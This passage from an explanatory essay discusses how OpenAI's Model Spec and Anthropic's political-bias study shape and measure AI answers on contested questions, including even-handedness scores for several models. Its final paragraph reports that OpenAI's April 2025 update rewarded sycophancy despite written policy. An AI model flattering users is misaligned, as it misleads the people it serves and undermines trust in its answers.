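On contested questions, developers rely heavily on written policies. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to take an objective point of view by default. They should state well-supported facts and, where there are several significant views, describe each fairly, explain how much evidence supports it and give it attention in proportion to that evidence. On the measles vaccine, a model following this policy would write something close to the even-handed answer shown earlier. Someone must still judge how well each view is supported, and specialists are well suited to that task.

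Anthropic makes a similar distinction in *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published in November 2025. It wants its Claude models to be factually accurate on every topic and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Part of the training rewards answers that fit certain traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Anthropic wrote these traits itself rather than relying on a panel of experts or a vote.

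To measure the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, for example an essay in favour of each party's health policy. A Claude model then judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and engaged. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Anthropic also counted how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Opus did so in 46% of answers and Sonnet in 28%, despite their similar scores for even-handedness, so a model can evidently treat both sides equally by writing two equally one-sided essays.

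Equal treatment is a reasonable test for disputed values, but it does not measure accuracy. A model equally willing to argue that vaccines cause autism and that they do not would score well on such a pair. It is also impossible to tell from the scores alone what produced them, because the models come from different companies and differ in training text, raters and written policies.

A written policy against a behaviour has little effect if training rewards that behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update, and OpenAI was using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply the Model Spec's principles. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over doubts about a model's behaviour, even when trial users like the model.
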